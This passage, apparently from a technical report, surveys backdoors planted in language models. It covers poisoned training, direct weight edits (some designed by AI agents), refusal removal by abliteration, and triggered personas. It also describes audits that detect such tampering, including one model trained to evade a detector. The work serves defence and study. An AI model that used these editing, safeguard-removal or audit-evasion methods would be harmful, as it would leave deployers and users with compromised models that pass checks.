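According to Zeng and colleagues, the central idea of Lazarus came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. While working as a coding agent in February 2026, the model discovered that dormant neurons could be edited and chained together. Researchers then spent months turning the finding into a tested method.

By November 2026, a cheap model could insert a simple backdoor on its own. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash to make a small model label positive reviews as negative whenever a trigger was present. They gave it a written description of this behaviour, several hundred labelled reviews, and tools for inspecting a model and changing its weights, but no training tools, editing formula or hint about where to edit.

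The 18 sessions, on three models of 0.8 to 3 billion parameters, took 16.5 minutes and cost $1.74 on average. The saved checkpoints mislabelled 99.2% of positive reviews containing the trigger when the reviews were of the kind used for editing, and 97.6% when they came from a different website. Average scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following fell by no more than 1.7 percentage points.

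The researchers tested selectivity more carefully than most, using four inputs that resembled the trigger. First attempts typically raised errors on the worst-affected input by 25 to 55 points. After the editing model received its results and revised the edit, the increase averaged 3.7 points. It rose to 9.9 points when edits designed on shorter reviews were tested on longer ones.

In 17 of the 18 sessions, the model chose to edit the final layer, where the trigger was easiest to tell apart from similar text. The one edit in the middle of a network needed a larger change and lowered that network's score on school mathematics by 6.25 points. In another session, the model rewrote a single neuron, changing 6,144 parameters, or 0.0005% of the total.

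Flipping a label is much easier than controlling a long answer or an agent's actions. Liu, Xu and colleagues also didn't compare the results with a human-designed edit, so their study shows that the process can be automated cheaply, but not that AI does it better than an expert.

The result also depends on which model does the editing. Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, let five language models read and change a target's weights without running the target or seeing any examples. All five succeeded on a tiny digit classifier, but only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra planted a working backdoor in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the one language model among the targets. The other four had success rates of 3.5% or less. The study has no complete record of failed attempts, so it can't show how often a new request to GPT-6 Astra would work.

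An attacker can make such an edit in more than one part of a model. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) describes two AI agents that attacked the same safety classifier for images and text. One agent changed the classifier's final layer, and the other changed the part that processes images.

### Comparison with poisoned training data

The older way to plant a backdoor is to train the model on examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour. This can work without access to the weights, because poisoned examples may reach a developer through public data. Direct editing requires write access to the checkpoint, which suppliers and insiders already have.

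Wang, Lu and Li compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which they had first trained to sort news articles. Poisoned training and direct editing both reached 100% success. Accuracy on ordinary articles was slightly higher after direct editing, at 94.5% and 95.2% compared with 94.0% and 94.9%. The methods differed most in how many weights they changed. Poisoned training changed more than 96%, while direct editing changed between 0.02% and 0.11%.

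Fine-tuning and direct editing are both inexpensive for a small model, but direct editing can need less data. Lazarus used 23 examples. In SteerEdit's tests, direct editing also did less damage than fine-tuning. It may soon require less skill as well, if AI editors can do with harder behaviours what they can already do with review labels.

Training works better than direct editing when the hidden behaviour is complex. Apart from SteerEdit, the direct edits described here produce a fixed command, a marker or a label, whereas training can teach a model a whole way of answering. Trained backdoors also have better evidence that they last. Zeng and colleagues cite work in which backdoors planted by fine-tuning survived further safety training, while Tanveer warns against assuming without tests that small direct edits survive.

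Training can produce a trigger that nobody planned. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mix of harmful and harmless examples. When 20% of the data was insecure code, the model gave almost no malicious answers to standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were malicious when the instructions resembled the format of the harmful examples. In a similar experiment, such hidden behaviour remained after training on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless conversations.

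### What persona localization adds

Lazarus looks for neurons that the model hardly needs, whereas research on persona circuits looks for the parts that matter most for its character. A backdoor has to stay dormant, which is easier in a neuron the model doesn't need than in an attention head that affects every conversation. The final layer suits many attackers for a different reason: an edit there can influence the next token directly.

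A backdoor can use the same weights as an edit made for an unrelated purpose. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour*, started from a repair in which GPT-6 Astra had changed 130,188 weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B to improve its mathematics. Mendoza-Smith then used gradient-based training on only those weights to make the model produce a harmless marker when the prompt contained a trigger. In freely generated text, the marker appeared for 94.7% of 283 prompts with the trigger and for none of the same prompts without it. On a second set of prompts, tags resembling the trigger produced the marker 6.0% of the time.

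With the hidden marker added, the repaired model still answered 50.5% of the competition problems in MATH-500 correctly, compared with 51.5% for the repair without the marker and 7.7% for the original model. If weights chosen for mathematics can hold a hidden marker, an attacker has little need to know which weights carry the persona, at least for a behaviour this simple.

Knowledge of personas would be more useful if the hidden behaviour were itself a persona. Fine-tuning can produce a persona that appears only when a trigger is present. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, 500 malicious examples with a trigger and 500 ordinary ones without it were enough to do this in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. Evil, sycophantic and hallucinating traits stayed near their normal levels without the trigger and rose sharply with it. When harmful requests were also worded to suit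 the evil character, the triggered models gave usable harmful answers to 89% and 95% of them. Without the trigger, they refused 95% and 97%.

In the Qwen model, activity along the evil persona vector also rose with the trigger. The study describes this evidence as correlational, so the result doesn't establish that the vector caused the behaviour. The experiment also didn't test whether the switch worked through a few heads or neurons.

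Preserving a model's default persona during training can also make a backdoor more selective. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, each with a trigger. Adding a penalty that preserved the default persona confined the bad behaviour more closely to the trigger without making the behaviour weaker. This was true for all four kinds of trigger tested, but the method was still a form of training and didn't depend on finding a persona circuit.

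No published work appears to have edited a model's weights directly to create a persona switch that a trigger activates. A search of preprints from June 2025 onwards found none, although one could exist elsewhere. The algebra behind SteerEdit would allow a persona vector to replace the compliance direction, but the resulting attack might not work, because steering the persona heads produced only modest evil scores and adding a trigger would not raise them.

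It's also unclear whether a hidden trigger would use the model's normal persona components. The nearest evidence comes from Gaperon, a family of models whose developers planted a harmless trigger during the original training that makes the models switch from English to another language. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that the trigger reuses attention heads that already handle language. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that in the 8B model, the trigger signal crosses the middle layers separately from the normal representation of language, so simple classifiers still label the text as English. These findings could describe different stages of the same process. If persona triggers behave similarly, studying the persona heads might explain part of how a switch works but miss the part that carries the trigger.

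Direct editing has made some backdoors easier to insert for people who can alter a checkpoint, mainly because it needs less data and does less damage to the model. Persona localization has not made backdoors easier to insert in any published attack. Training is still a better way to create a hidden malicious persona than editing weights.

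## Detecting a removed refusal or a changed persona

Cryptography can show where a checkpoint came from, but not how the model will behave. To find out whether someone has removed a model's refusals or changed its persona, a defender has to examine its weights, activations or answers, and preferably compare them with those of a trusted original.

### Hashes, signatures and lineage

A hash is a short string that a program computes from every byte of a file. Changing one weight changes the string, so a matching hash shows that the recipient has exactly the file that the publisher hashed. A mismatch shows only that the files differ, because a harmless conversion to a smaller number format changes the hash just as abliteration does.

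A publisher can sign a model's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can then check that the key's holder approved that hash. Because a model usually consists of many files, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a single list of all their hashes. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has created a standard format for such signatures. A signer can also attest to the process and data that produced the model, or to its score on a test, but the recipient still has to decide whether to believe the signer.

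Google (2023) argued that signatures make attacks like PoisonGPT detectable, since a tampered model either fails verification or can be traced to whoever signed it. This protects people who accept only the original developer's signature. But a supplier can validly sign an abliterated model under their own name. An insider can also alter the weights before the developer signs them, so CoSAI advises signing as soon as possible after training. CoSAI also states that signing alone does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

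Hashes can't link a fine-tuned model to its ancestor, because every changed file has a new hash. Lineage tests compare the weights themselves. The simplest ones measure how similar the corresponding weights are, but someone can defeat them by reordering a model's neurons, which leaves its answers unchanged. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, avoid this problem by multiplying each feed-forward block's output and input matrices:

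$$M = W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}.$$

Suppose the residual stream had only one number and the block had two neurons, with input weights of 2 and 1 and output weights of 3 and 5. The product is 2 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 11. Swapping the neurons gives the same sum. So does doubling the first neuron's input weight and halving its output weight, since 4 × 1.5 is also 6.

Independently trained models also turned out to have something in common, a component of $M$ along the identity matrix. Thakur and Khoury therefore subtract it,

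$$R = M - \frac{\operatorname{tr}(M)}{d}\,I,$$

where $\operatorname{tr}(M)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries and $d$ is the length of the residual stream. They then average the cosine similarities between the two models' versions of $R$ over all blocks.

Compared with the original Llama-2-7B, its official chat version scored 0.995, and CodeLlama, which was trained much further, scored 0.336. Seven independently trained models with the same architecture all scored below 0.001. Reordering the neurons in four public fine-tuned models did not change this score but cut ordinary weight similarity by more than 93%.

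The score shows shared ancestry but not which model came first. It also can't detect distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate another's answers without inheriting its weights. *modelDNA* (2026), a lineage tool that can return no verdict when the evidence is unclear, has the same limitation. Since abliteration changes so little of each matrix, an abliterated copy should score close to 1. A lineage test can therefore confirm that a checkpoint descends from a well-known model without showing whether its refusals have been removed.

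### The trace of a deleted direction

A reference checkpoint lets a defender subtract one set of weights from the other. In the earlier example of directional ablation, the refusal direction was $r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the edit changed the matrix by

$$\Delta W = W' - W = -\begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 0.48 \\ 0.96 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix} = -\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

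Both columns of the change are multiples of $r$, so the change has rank one. When it is written as a column times a row, the row depends on the matrix being edited, but the column is always $r$. After plain ablation, a defender can therefore recover the deleted direction from the difference between the original and edited weights.

Full deletion can also leave a trace that is detectable without a reference model. The edited matrix can't write anything along $r$, so its smallest singular value drops to zero. According to *Cleave* (2026), a paper on removing safeguards and auditing for their removal, checks for this collapse fail unless the edit removes exactly the whole component, and no check of a single matrix can distinguish safeguard removal from harmless low-rank fine-tuning. Changes along the same vector in many matrices are probably a more distinctive sign, since harmless training is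 less likely to produce them.

Several of the variants that Young compared would make the trace less clear. If an edit uses a different direction in each layer, every change still has rank one, but the changes no longer point the same way. Deleting four directions can leave a change of rank four. Restoring the rows of each matrix to their original length adds another change, so in the example the strongest direction would account for about 89% of the squared size of the total change instead of all of it. ARA doesn't search for a refusal direction, so the change it leaves may not have rank one. Rounding adds small errors throughout the file, as it did in GLM-5.3-Flash, and any later fine-tuning adds more changes.

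### Measuring how a model separates harmful prompts

A defender can also run the model and look for the effect of an edit in its activations. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a scanner that takes 10 to 40 seconds per model. It finds the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts, then measures how many standard deviations separate the two groups along that direction. If harmful prompts average 5, harmless ones average 1 and the standard deviation is 1, the separation is 4. The scanner passes models that score above 3.5 and needs no reference for this check.

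Abliteration lowered the separation in Llama-3.1-8B from 5.67 to 3.33, so the scanner flagged the edited model. But an abliterated Gemma-2-9B scored 4.54, barely below the original's 4.66, even though it complied with all 20 harmful test requests. Both edits are called abliteration, but they used different procedures. Gemma rescales each block's output before adding it to the residual stream, and the person who edited it reported that the usual method gave different results on Gemma.

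The scanner also passed DarkIdol, an uncensored fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B that complied with nearly every request. But it flagged the developer's own release of Mistral-7B-Instruct, which scored 1.39 and complied with 95% of the requests. The score measures how strongly a model separates the two kinds of prompt, which doesn't show whether anyone has tampered with the model. The score is also imprecise, since 26 of 42 measurements on 14 models had confidence intervals that crossed the pass mark.

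With a reference, the scanner can also check whether the direction has moved. In the abliterated Llama, its cosine similarity to the original direction was 0.55, well below the required 0.8. Messenger also counts the edited Gemma as detected, which is generous because at the layer with the clearest separation, the similarity was 0.83 and the separation had fallen by about 15%, both within the scanner's limits. The similarity did drop to 0.70 elsewhere. DarkIdol kept both its separation and its direction. Its training may have changed mainly how the last layers turn activations into words, but nobody has documented that training.

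### An audit that combines weights and activations

*Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) combined the two kinds of evidence. Its registry held 273 checkpoints from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and from Qwen models trained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning, but it evaluated only 94 of them because computing power was limited. An automatic judge had found 57 of these to be uncensored, and the other 37 were harmless fine-tunes and merges (models made by averaging or combining existing ones).

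The activation signal compares how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie along the reference model's own refusal directions:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{gap in the suspect}}{\text{gap in the reference}}.$$

If harmful and harmless prompts differ by 2 in the reference model and by 0.4 in the suspect model, the ratio $\rho$ is 0.2. An intact model has a ratio near 1, and removing refusal moves it towards 0.

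The weight signal measures how much of the change in each matrix lies along its strongest direction:

$$E_1 = \text{average of } \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the weight difference, $\sigma_1$ is the largest, and the average covers the attention and feed-forward output projections in the middle third of the network. For a single matrix, this is the inverse of the stable rank used earlier to measure how widely training spreads refusal. Singular values of 3 and 1 give 0.9, and a rank-one change gives exactly 1. The signal comes from Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, who showed that the strongest directions of a weight difference often correspond to newly learned behaviour.

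Hurtado converts each signal to standard deviations from its average and adds the two, so that a low $\rho$ and a high $E_1$ both raise the score. The table compares this sum with each signal alone and with Messenger's scanner when that scanner has a reference. For the last three columns, Hurtado set the threshold using all but one model family and tested it on the remaining family.

| Method | AUROC | Uncensored models detected | Harmless models flagged | Balanced accuracy |
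|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation signal | 0.84 | 83% | 27% | 0.78 |
| Weight signal | 0.90 | 72% | 11% | 0.81 |
| Both signals | 0.95 | 90% | 11% | 0.89 |
| Messenger's scanner | 0.66 | 42% | 20% | 0.61 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen uncensored model scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The 57 uncensored and 37 harmless models form 2,109 pairs, and the combined score ranked about 2,000 of them correctly. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of uncensored models detected and the share of harmless models not flagged.

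The audit is accurate enough to sort checkpoints but not to reject them automatically. Suppose a repository receives 1,000 altered checkpoints, of which 20 have lost their refusals. At the rates in the table, the audit would catch 18 of those and also flag about 108 harmless ones, so only one flag in seven would be correct. The estimated false-alarm rate is based on 37 models, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%. Hurtado therefore recommends reviewing flagged checkpoints manually.

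The activation signal fails when an edit removes refusal along several directions, because one difference in means captures only part of the change. It is also less reliable for models trained to reason at length, because their decision to refuse may form in the written reasoning, after the point where the audit measures activations. The weight signal often detects these cases because the edits still have low rank. With a threshold fitted to all 94 checkpoints, the combined audit missed only four uncensored models, all ordinary abliterations.

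The weight signal responds to any concentrated change. The combined audit wrongly flagged two of nine merges and three of 26 harmless fine-tunes. When Hurtado deleted a direction at right angles to the refusal direction, the weight signal reached its maximum although the model gave no unsafe answers. It also reached its maximum after Abu Shairah and colleagues' defence, training with long refusals, had restored refusal to an abliterated model. Checking whether the change lay along the refusal direction didn't help, because strengthening refusal changes the weights along that direction too. None of the 37 harmless models had been trained this way, so the audit might raise more false alarms among models that developers have hardened.

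Both signals depend on an untampered reference model. Using the pretrained version of Qwen3 as the reference instead of its chat version lowered $E_1$ from 1 to 0.77, which was still high enough for detection. But the audit missed both suspect models that Hurtado compared with references whose refusals had also been removed. Recipients should therefore verify the reference against the developer's signed hash and not take it from whoever uploaded the suspect model.

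A model's owner can also train it to pass the audit. Hurtado trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against the detector's scores until it passed, and it still gave unsafe answers to all 20 test requests. Its MMLU score fell by only one percentage point and its GSM8K score by six. This was one small model, but it shows that passing the audit doesn't guarantee that refusal is intact. Ordinary fine-tuning that removed refusal from six other Qwen models didn't hide the weight signal, so an attacker would have to deliberately train against the detector.

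### Comparing a suspect's persona with the original's

Refusal audits can miss a persona that is sycophantic or biased but still refuses harmful requests. To check for one, a defender can take persona vectors from the reference and measure how far the suspect has moved along them. If $\bar h$ is a model's average activation on a fixed set of prompts and $d_t$ is the direction for trait $t$, the shift is

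$$\Delta s_t = (\bar h_{\text{suspect}} - \bar h_{\text{reference}}) \cdot d_t.$$

If the suspect's average is (1, 2), the reference's is (3, 1), and the harmlessness direction is (1, 0), the shift along that direction is −2, which means the suspect has moved away from harmlessness. The Assistant Axis could serve as one of the directions. Both models must answer the same prompts, because Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on that axis can drift during a conversation even when its weights stay the same.

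Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested a method of this kind in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, using seven directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, willingness to accept correction, sycophancy and confidence. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and measured how far each saved checkpoint had shifted along these directions on 115 neutral prompts. For each model, they fitted a predictor that used the seven shifts to estimate how often a checkpoint would give malicious answers.

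They then applied the predictors to 468 checkpoints trained on three datasets that they had not used for fitting. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. The monitor missed 1.8% of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the others. A version that used only an evil persona vector missed 14.7% and wrongly flagged 8.4%. The checkpoints came from 36 training runs, so many were near copies of one another, and the error rates are less certain than they would be with 468 independent checkpoints.

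The seven-part profile helped because harmless training also moves a model. Two Llama checkpoints had moved almost equally far along the main direction of change, and only the full profile distinguished the one that gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time from the one that gave them 29.2% of the time.

The monitor was built for a developer watching its own training, who can fit the predictor on examples of good and bad fine-tuning. A recipient with a single suspect file would have to produce those examples first. All the main tests also used LoRA, and it isn't clear how well persona comparison works when a supplier trains every weight. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment on a 32-billion-parameter model in which LoRA training on insecure code shifted the model along a persona direction, but full fine-tuning on the same data did not.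 In smaller models, Nghiem and colleagues found that dangerous training moved the model in nearly the same direction with LoRA as with full fine-tuning, with cosine similarities of at least 0.91. But full fine-tuning reached its maximum shift within ten steps, so the size of the shift no longer tracked the progress of misalignment.

Reading a model's answers is an alternative to measuring its activations. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared fine-tuned models with their originals, using a language model to describe the differences in one method and sparse autoencoder features in the other. Both methods detected that a Qwen model had started to give harmful and unethical advice, but neither detected that a Gemma model had learned to assume its user was a woman. The differences they reported in the Gemma model were real side effects of the training. Both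 methods might also miss a mildly biased persona.

Subtracting the original weights would also reveal a persona edit confined to three attention heads, but Hurtado's audit might miss it because its weight signal averages over many matrices. The persona comparison can detect an edit anywhere in the model, as long as the edit shifts the activations that the defender measures. Localizing an edit therefore does little to hide it from a defender who has the original model.

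### Comparing two models head by head

Once a comparison shows that a model has changed, a defender may want to know which parts produce the new behaviour. An exploratory experiment looked for these parts in models trained with LoRA to give bad medical advice, which is narrower than a malicious persona and different from removed refusal. The researcher ran the altered Qwen2.5-7B and its original on the same questions and copied the original's activations into the altered model one part at a time, covering 784 attention heads and 224 slices of the feed-forward blocks. A search then built up a set of parts that restored safe answers without harming performance on science questions.

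The search chose 17 attention heads. On 36 new medical questions, a language model judged the answers without knowing which version had written them:

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Altered | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Altered, with 17 heads restored | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Altered, with one direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Altered, with safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |

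The repair carried over to Llama-3.1-8B after the researcher adjusted the search, raising safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original. It worked only while both models were running, because the researcher didn't save it in the weights. The search also needed questions that brought out the bad advice, so it could not have found a behaviour that nobody suspected.

The size of the weight change from training was a poor way to find these heads. Across all the candidates, it had a slight negative correlation (−0.17) with how much restoring a part helped. A small change early in a network can alter what many later heads do, so a defender who restored only the most heavily edited parts might leave the behaviour in place.

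The experiment also gives weak evidence that bad behaviour is harder to install than to remove. Adding the altered model's direction to the original model lowered its safe answers from 14 to 9 out of 15, but adding a random direction of the same size lowered them to 12. Only two answers with the altered model's direction were unsafe, compared with one with the random direction. The researcher didn't report the more direct test of copying the altered model's heads into the original.

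Repairing a model can also have side effects. In a separate test, the same researcher switched off 17 parts of a model to reduce sycophancy, agreeableness and conscientiousness together. The share of answers that fitted a psychopathic character rose from 9% to 35%. This result comes from a single run of two-choice questions, but it suggests that a defender who suppresses one trait should check others. Anyone who doesn't need the fine-tuned abilities can avoid the problem by going back to the original checkpoint.

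### Malicious or legitimate fine-tuning

A difference from the reference doesn't prove malice, even if it looks unusual. Tanveer found weight anomalies in a model after harmless adaptation. A defender can check whether the change matches the supplier's description.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, tried to read the purpose of fine-tuning from the weights alone. Their method, TRACE, starts by training copies of the original model on harmful compliance, on refusals and on ordinary tasks. It averages the weight changes into a harmful prototype $\mu_C$ and a harmless one $\mu_N$, then finds the mixture that best matches the suspect's change:

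$$\Delta W \approx \gamma_C\,\mu_C + \gamma_N\,\mu_N, \qquad s_H = \frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C + \gamma_N}.$$

Neither coefficient can be negative. If the best match uses 0.3 of the harmful prototype and 0.9 of the harmless one, $s_H$ is 0.25. This score is a position between the two references. It does not mean that a quarter of the training data was harmful.

In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the TRACE score rose with the harmful share of the training data, with rank correlations of at least 0.986. The most informative test used pairs of models trained on identical harmful requests, one with compliant answers and the other with refusals. TRACE separated them with an AUROC of 0.988, compared with 0.744 for the size of the weight change and 0.566 for a method adapted from Zhong and Raghunathan's. It therefore responded to what the model had learned to do with the requests, not just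 to their presence in the data. Four to eight training runs of each kind gave results close to those from the full set of 16.

TRACE and Hurtado's audit can each detect changes that the other misses. The standard version of TRACE uses the query and value weights in the attention layers, which ordinary directional ablation doesn't change. The weight signal in Hurtado's audit is based on output projections, which stay the same if a supplier trains an adapter only on query and value weights. A defender could run both, or extend TRACE to more matrices, which would require prototypes trained on those matrices too.

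To detect a changed persona, it may be most useful to compare the model with a harmless one trained for the same purpose. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compares a model trained on bad advice with one trained on good advice from the same field, so that changes due to the subject matter largely cancel out. Someone who receives a supposed customer-service model could similarly fine-tune the original model on ordinary customer-service conversations. If the supplier's model had moved much further along the sycophancy direction than this control, its customer-service purpose would not be enough to explain the shift.

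## Detecting a hidden backdoor in a checkpoint

The audits for missing refusals and changed personas rely on differences that show up on ordinary prompts. A backdoored model responds to those prompts almost exactly as the original did, so a defender has to find the trigger or a trace of the backdoor in the weights.

### Why ordinary tests miss the trigger

A test reveals a backdoor only if its input contains the trigger. If one prompt in a million contained it, running 100,000 prompts would give less than a 10% chance of seeing the hidden behaviour even once. A systematic search is infeasible for all but the shortest triggers. One of the small models that Khilar (2026) studied in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows about 5.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> four-token phrases. Trying them all at a million a second would take roughly 185,000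 years.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists possible triggers other than phrases: dates, the content of a web page or email, the permissions an agent holds, and conditions that build up over several turns of a conversation. Testing a checkpoint in a chat window therefore reveals little about how it will behave inside agent software, which supplies many inputs that a chat does not.

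Benchmarks don't help much either. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, compared backdoored models with clean models fine-tuned in the same way and found that average accuracy on four general tests differed by no more than about 2.5%. Scores on one test, TruthfulQA, differed by up to 10%. They were lower when the backdoor suppressed refusal and higher when it changed the tone of answers, but a defender would need the matching clean model to detect the difference.

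Many backdoors also respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger, so a defender may need only an approximate trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tried random subsets of a trigger's tokens on models they had backdoored. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that quite different words could also activate a backdoor. Some backdoors are more specific to their trigger. The edits that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash designed and then revised raised errors on similar inputs by only a few percentage points.

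### Edited neurons in the final block

The Lazarus attack rewrites a few neurons in a model's last feed-forward block. Zeng and colleagues also built a detector that examines this block and needs no reference checkpoint. Each neuron there has three weight vectors. Two of them, $g$ and $u$, determine how active the neuron becomes, and the third, $d$, is the vector it writes. One feature adds the logarithms of their lengths,

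$$s_n = \log\lVert g_n\rVert + \log\lVert u_n\rVert + \log\lVert d_n\rVert,$$

and measures how far neuron $n$ lies from the others in the block. If ordinary neurons have lengths near 1, their scores are near 0, while lengths of 3, 3 and 4 give a score of about 3.6. A neuron that is moderately unusual in all three respects therefore stands out. A second feature ranks the neurons by each length separately and looks for one near the top or bottom of all three rankings.

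Zeng and colleagues based these two features on how language models had inspected edited checkpoints. They derived three more from the design of the attack: whether $g$ and $u$ point the same way, whether $d$ points towards a particular token, and whether $d$ is unusually long. They combined all five in a logistic regression, which converts their weighted sum into a probability, and fitted it on 151 checkpoints.

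On the remaining 66 checkpoints, the detector found 32 of the 35 edited ones (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7%). Used alone, the two features taken from language models also found 32 edited checkpoints but wrongly flagged 10 clean ones. The three features based on the attack's design found 28 and wrongly flagged 3.

These rates are probably optimistic for attacks in general. All 114 edited checkpoints in the study were variants of three base models with the same kind of edit, so the test set included checkpoints very similar to the training examples. Zeng and colleagues say the detector still needs testing on other kinds of edits. The test also included only 31 clean models, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%.

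Zeng and colleagues then asked GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to audit whole checkpoints. Each audit had a fresh session and a two-hour limit. The auditors could examine the weights and run the model, but they had no reference and no hint about the attack. They could call a checkpoint tampered with or clean, or leave the question open.

| Auditor | Actual state | Called tampered | Called clean | No decision |
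|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

GPT-6 Astra was nearly always right when it reported tampering, but it never declared a checkpoint clean. Claude Opus 5.5 declared 143 clean, and about a third of those had a backdoor. A report of tampering from either model is therefore much better evidence than a report that a checkpoint is clean. Both models had lower false-alarm rates than the five-feature detector but found fewer of the edits.

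### The change that fine-tuning leaves

Detectors of trained backdoors often compare a suspect model's weights with those of the original model. This comparison can't help an outsider who suspects that an insider at the original developer planted the backdoor, because the outsider has no clean version to compare against.

LoRA adapters make the subtraction unnecessary when suppliers distribute them as separate files, since the adapter is itself the weight change. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, computed five statistics for each of the four attention matrices in one layer. Two of them measure the size of the change. Another measures how concentrated the change is, like the weight signal in Hurtado's audit but without squaring the singular values $\sigma_i$:

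$$E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_i \sigma_i}.$$

The remaining two measure how evenly the singular values are spread and whether a few entries of the matrix are much larger than the rest. A simple link between a trigger and a response should produce a more concentrated change than ordinary training does.

For each of three model families, the researchers fitted a detector on 400 harmless and 100 poisoned adapters. It then classified 50 new adapters of each kind without error. The test was easy because the detector had seen the same two kinds of trigger during fitting and every adapter had the same rank. The most informative statistic also varied between model families. Khilar cites a study in which this approach separated poisoned from harmless adapters perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but reached an AUROC of only 0.65 at 7 billion.

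Khilar's method, published in November 2026, is meant to identify the backdoor's trigger. Training a model to respond to a trigger token should change how strongly its early layers react to that token. Khilar therefore measured how strongly the weight change acts on the activations of each token in the vocabulary. These activations come from the trusted base model, so the defender never has to run the suspect checkpoint.

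The raw measurement is almost useless because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the task. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one model, the token rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar corrected for this by comparing each token's score $s_t$ with its scores in a few clean fine-tunes,

$$z_t = \frac{s_t - \text{clean average}}{\text{clean standard deviation}}.$$

If a token scores 5 in the suspect checkpoint and the clean average is 4.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, it is only 0.4 standard deviations above average. A token that scores 2 is 6 standard deviations above average if its clean average is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.25. Five clean fine-tunes were enough for the comparison.

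Khilar fixed the procedure before creating the trigger designs for the main test. On SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. The hidden behaviour was a form of sycophancy, in which the models normally answered correctly but agreed with the user's mistaken suggestion when the trigger was present. This is one of the few detection tests on something like a hidden persona trait, although the models were very small and the task was artificial.

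The backdoor did not depend on the weights that revealed the trigger. When Khilar restored all of those weights to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. A defender could use the method to find a trigger and confirm the backdoor, but would need another way to remove it.

### A one-page summary of the weights

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, translates the weight change into words. Every token has an output vector, and a token scores higher when its vector points in the same direction as the model's final residual stream. If a weight change adds (2, 0) to that stream, the score of a token with the vector (1, 0) rises by 2 and the score of a token with (−1, 0) falls by 2. A script scores the main parts of the change against the whole vocabulary and lists the most affected tokens on one page. A language model then reads the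 page along with a short brief on what the fine-tuning was supposed to do.

Bulut tested this on Gemma 3 270M with a backdoor that made generated code send its web requests to the wrong host. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models, described the change correctly in all 40, and wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean models. It flagged none of the 47 when Bulut removed the rows that showed the redirection, but 41 when he removed the same number of other rows. When the brief said the redirection was intended, the reviewer flagged only one. The verdicts therefore depended on evidence of the redirection and on what the supplier had agreed to do, which a detector that only looks for unusual weights can't take into account.

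In other tests, the reviewer caught none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, none of 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the host's name, and 6 of 15 that added an extra request. A short script with fixed rules did about as well as the language model on the same page. Its balanced accuracy was 88.8%, compared with the model's 92.8%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

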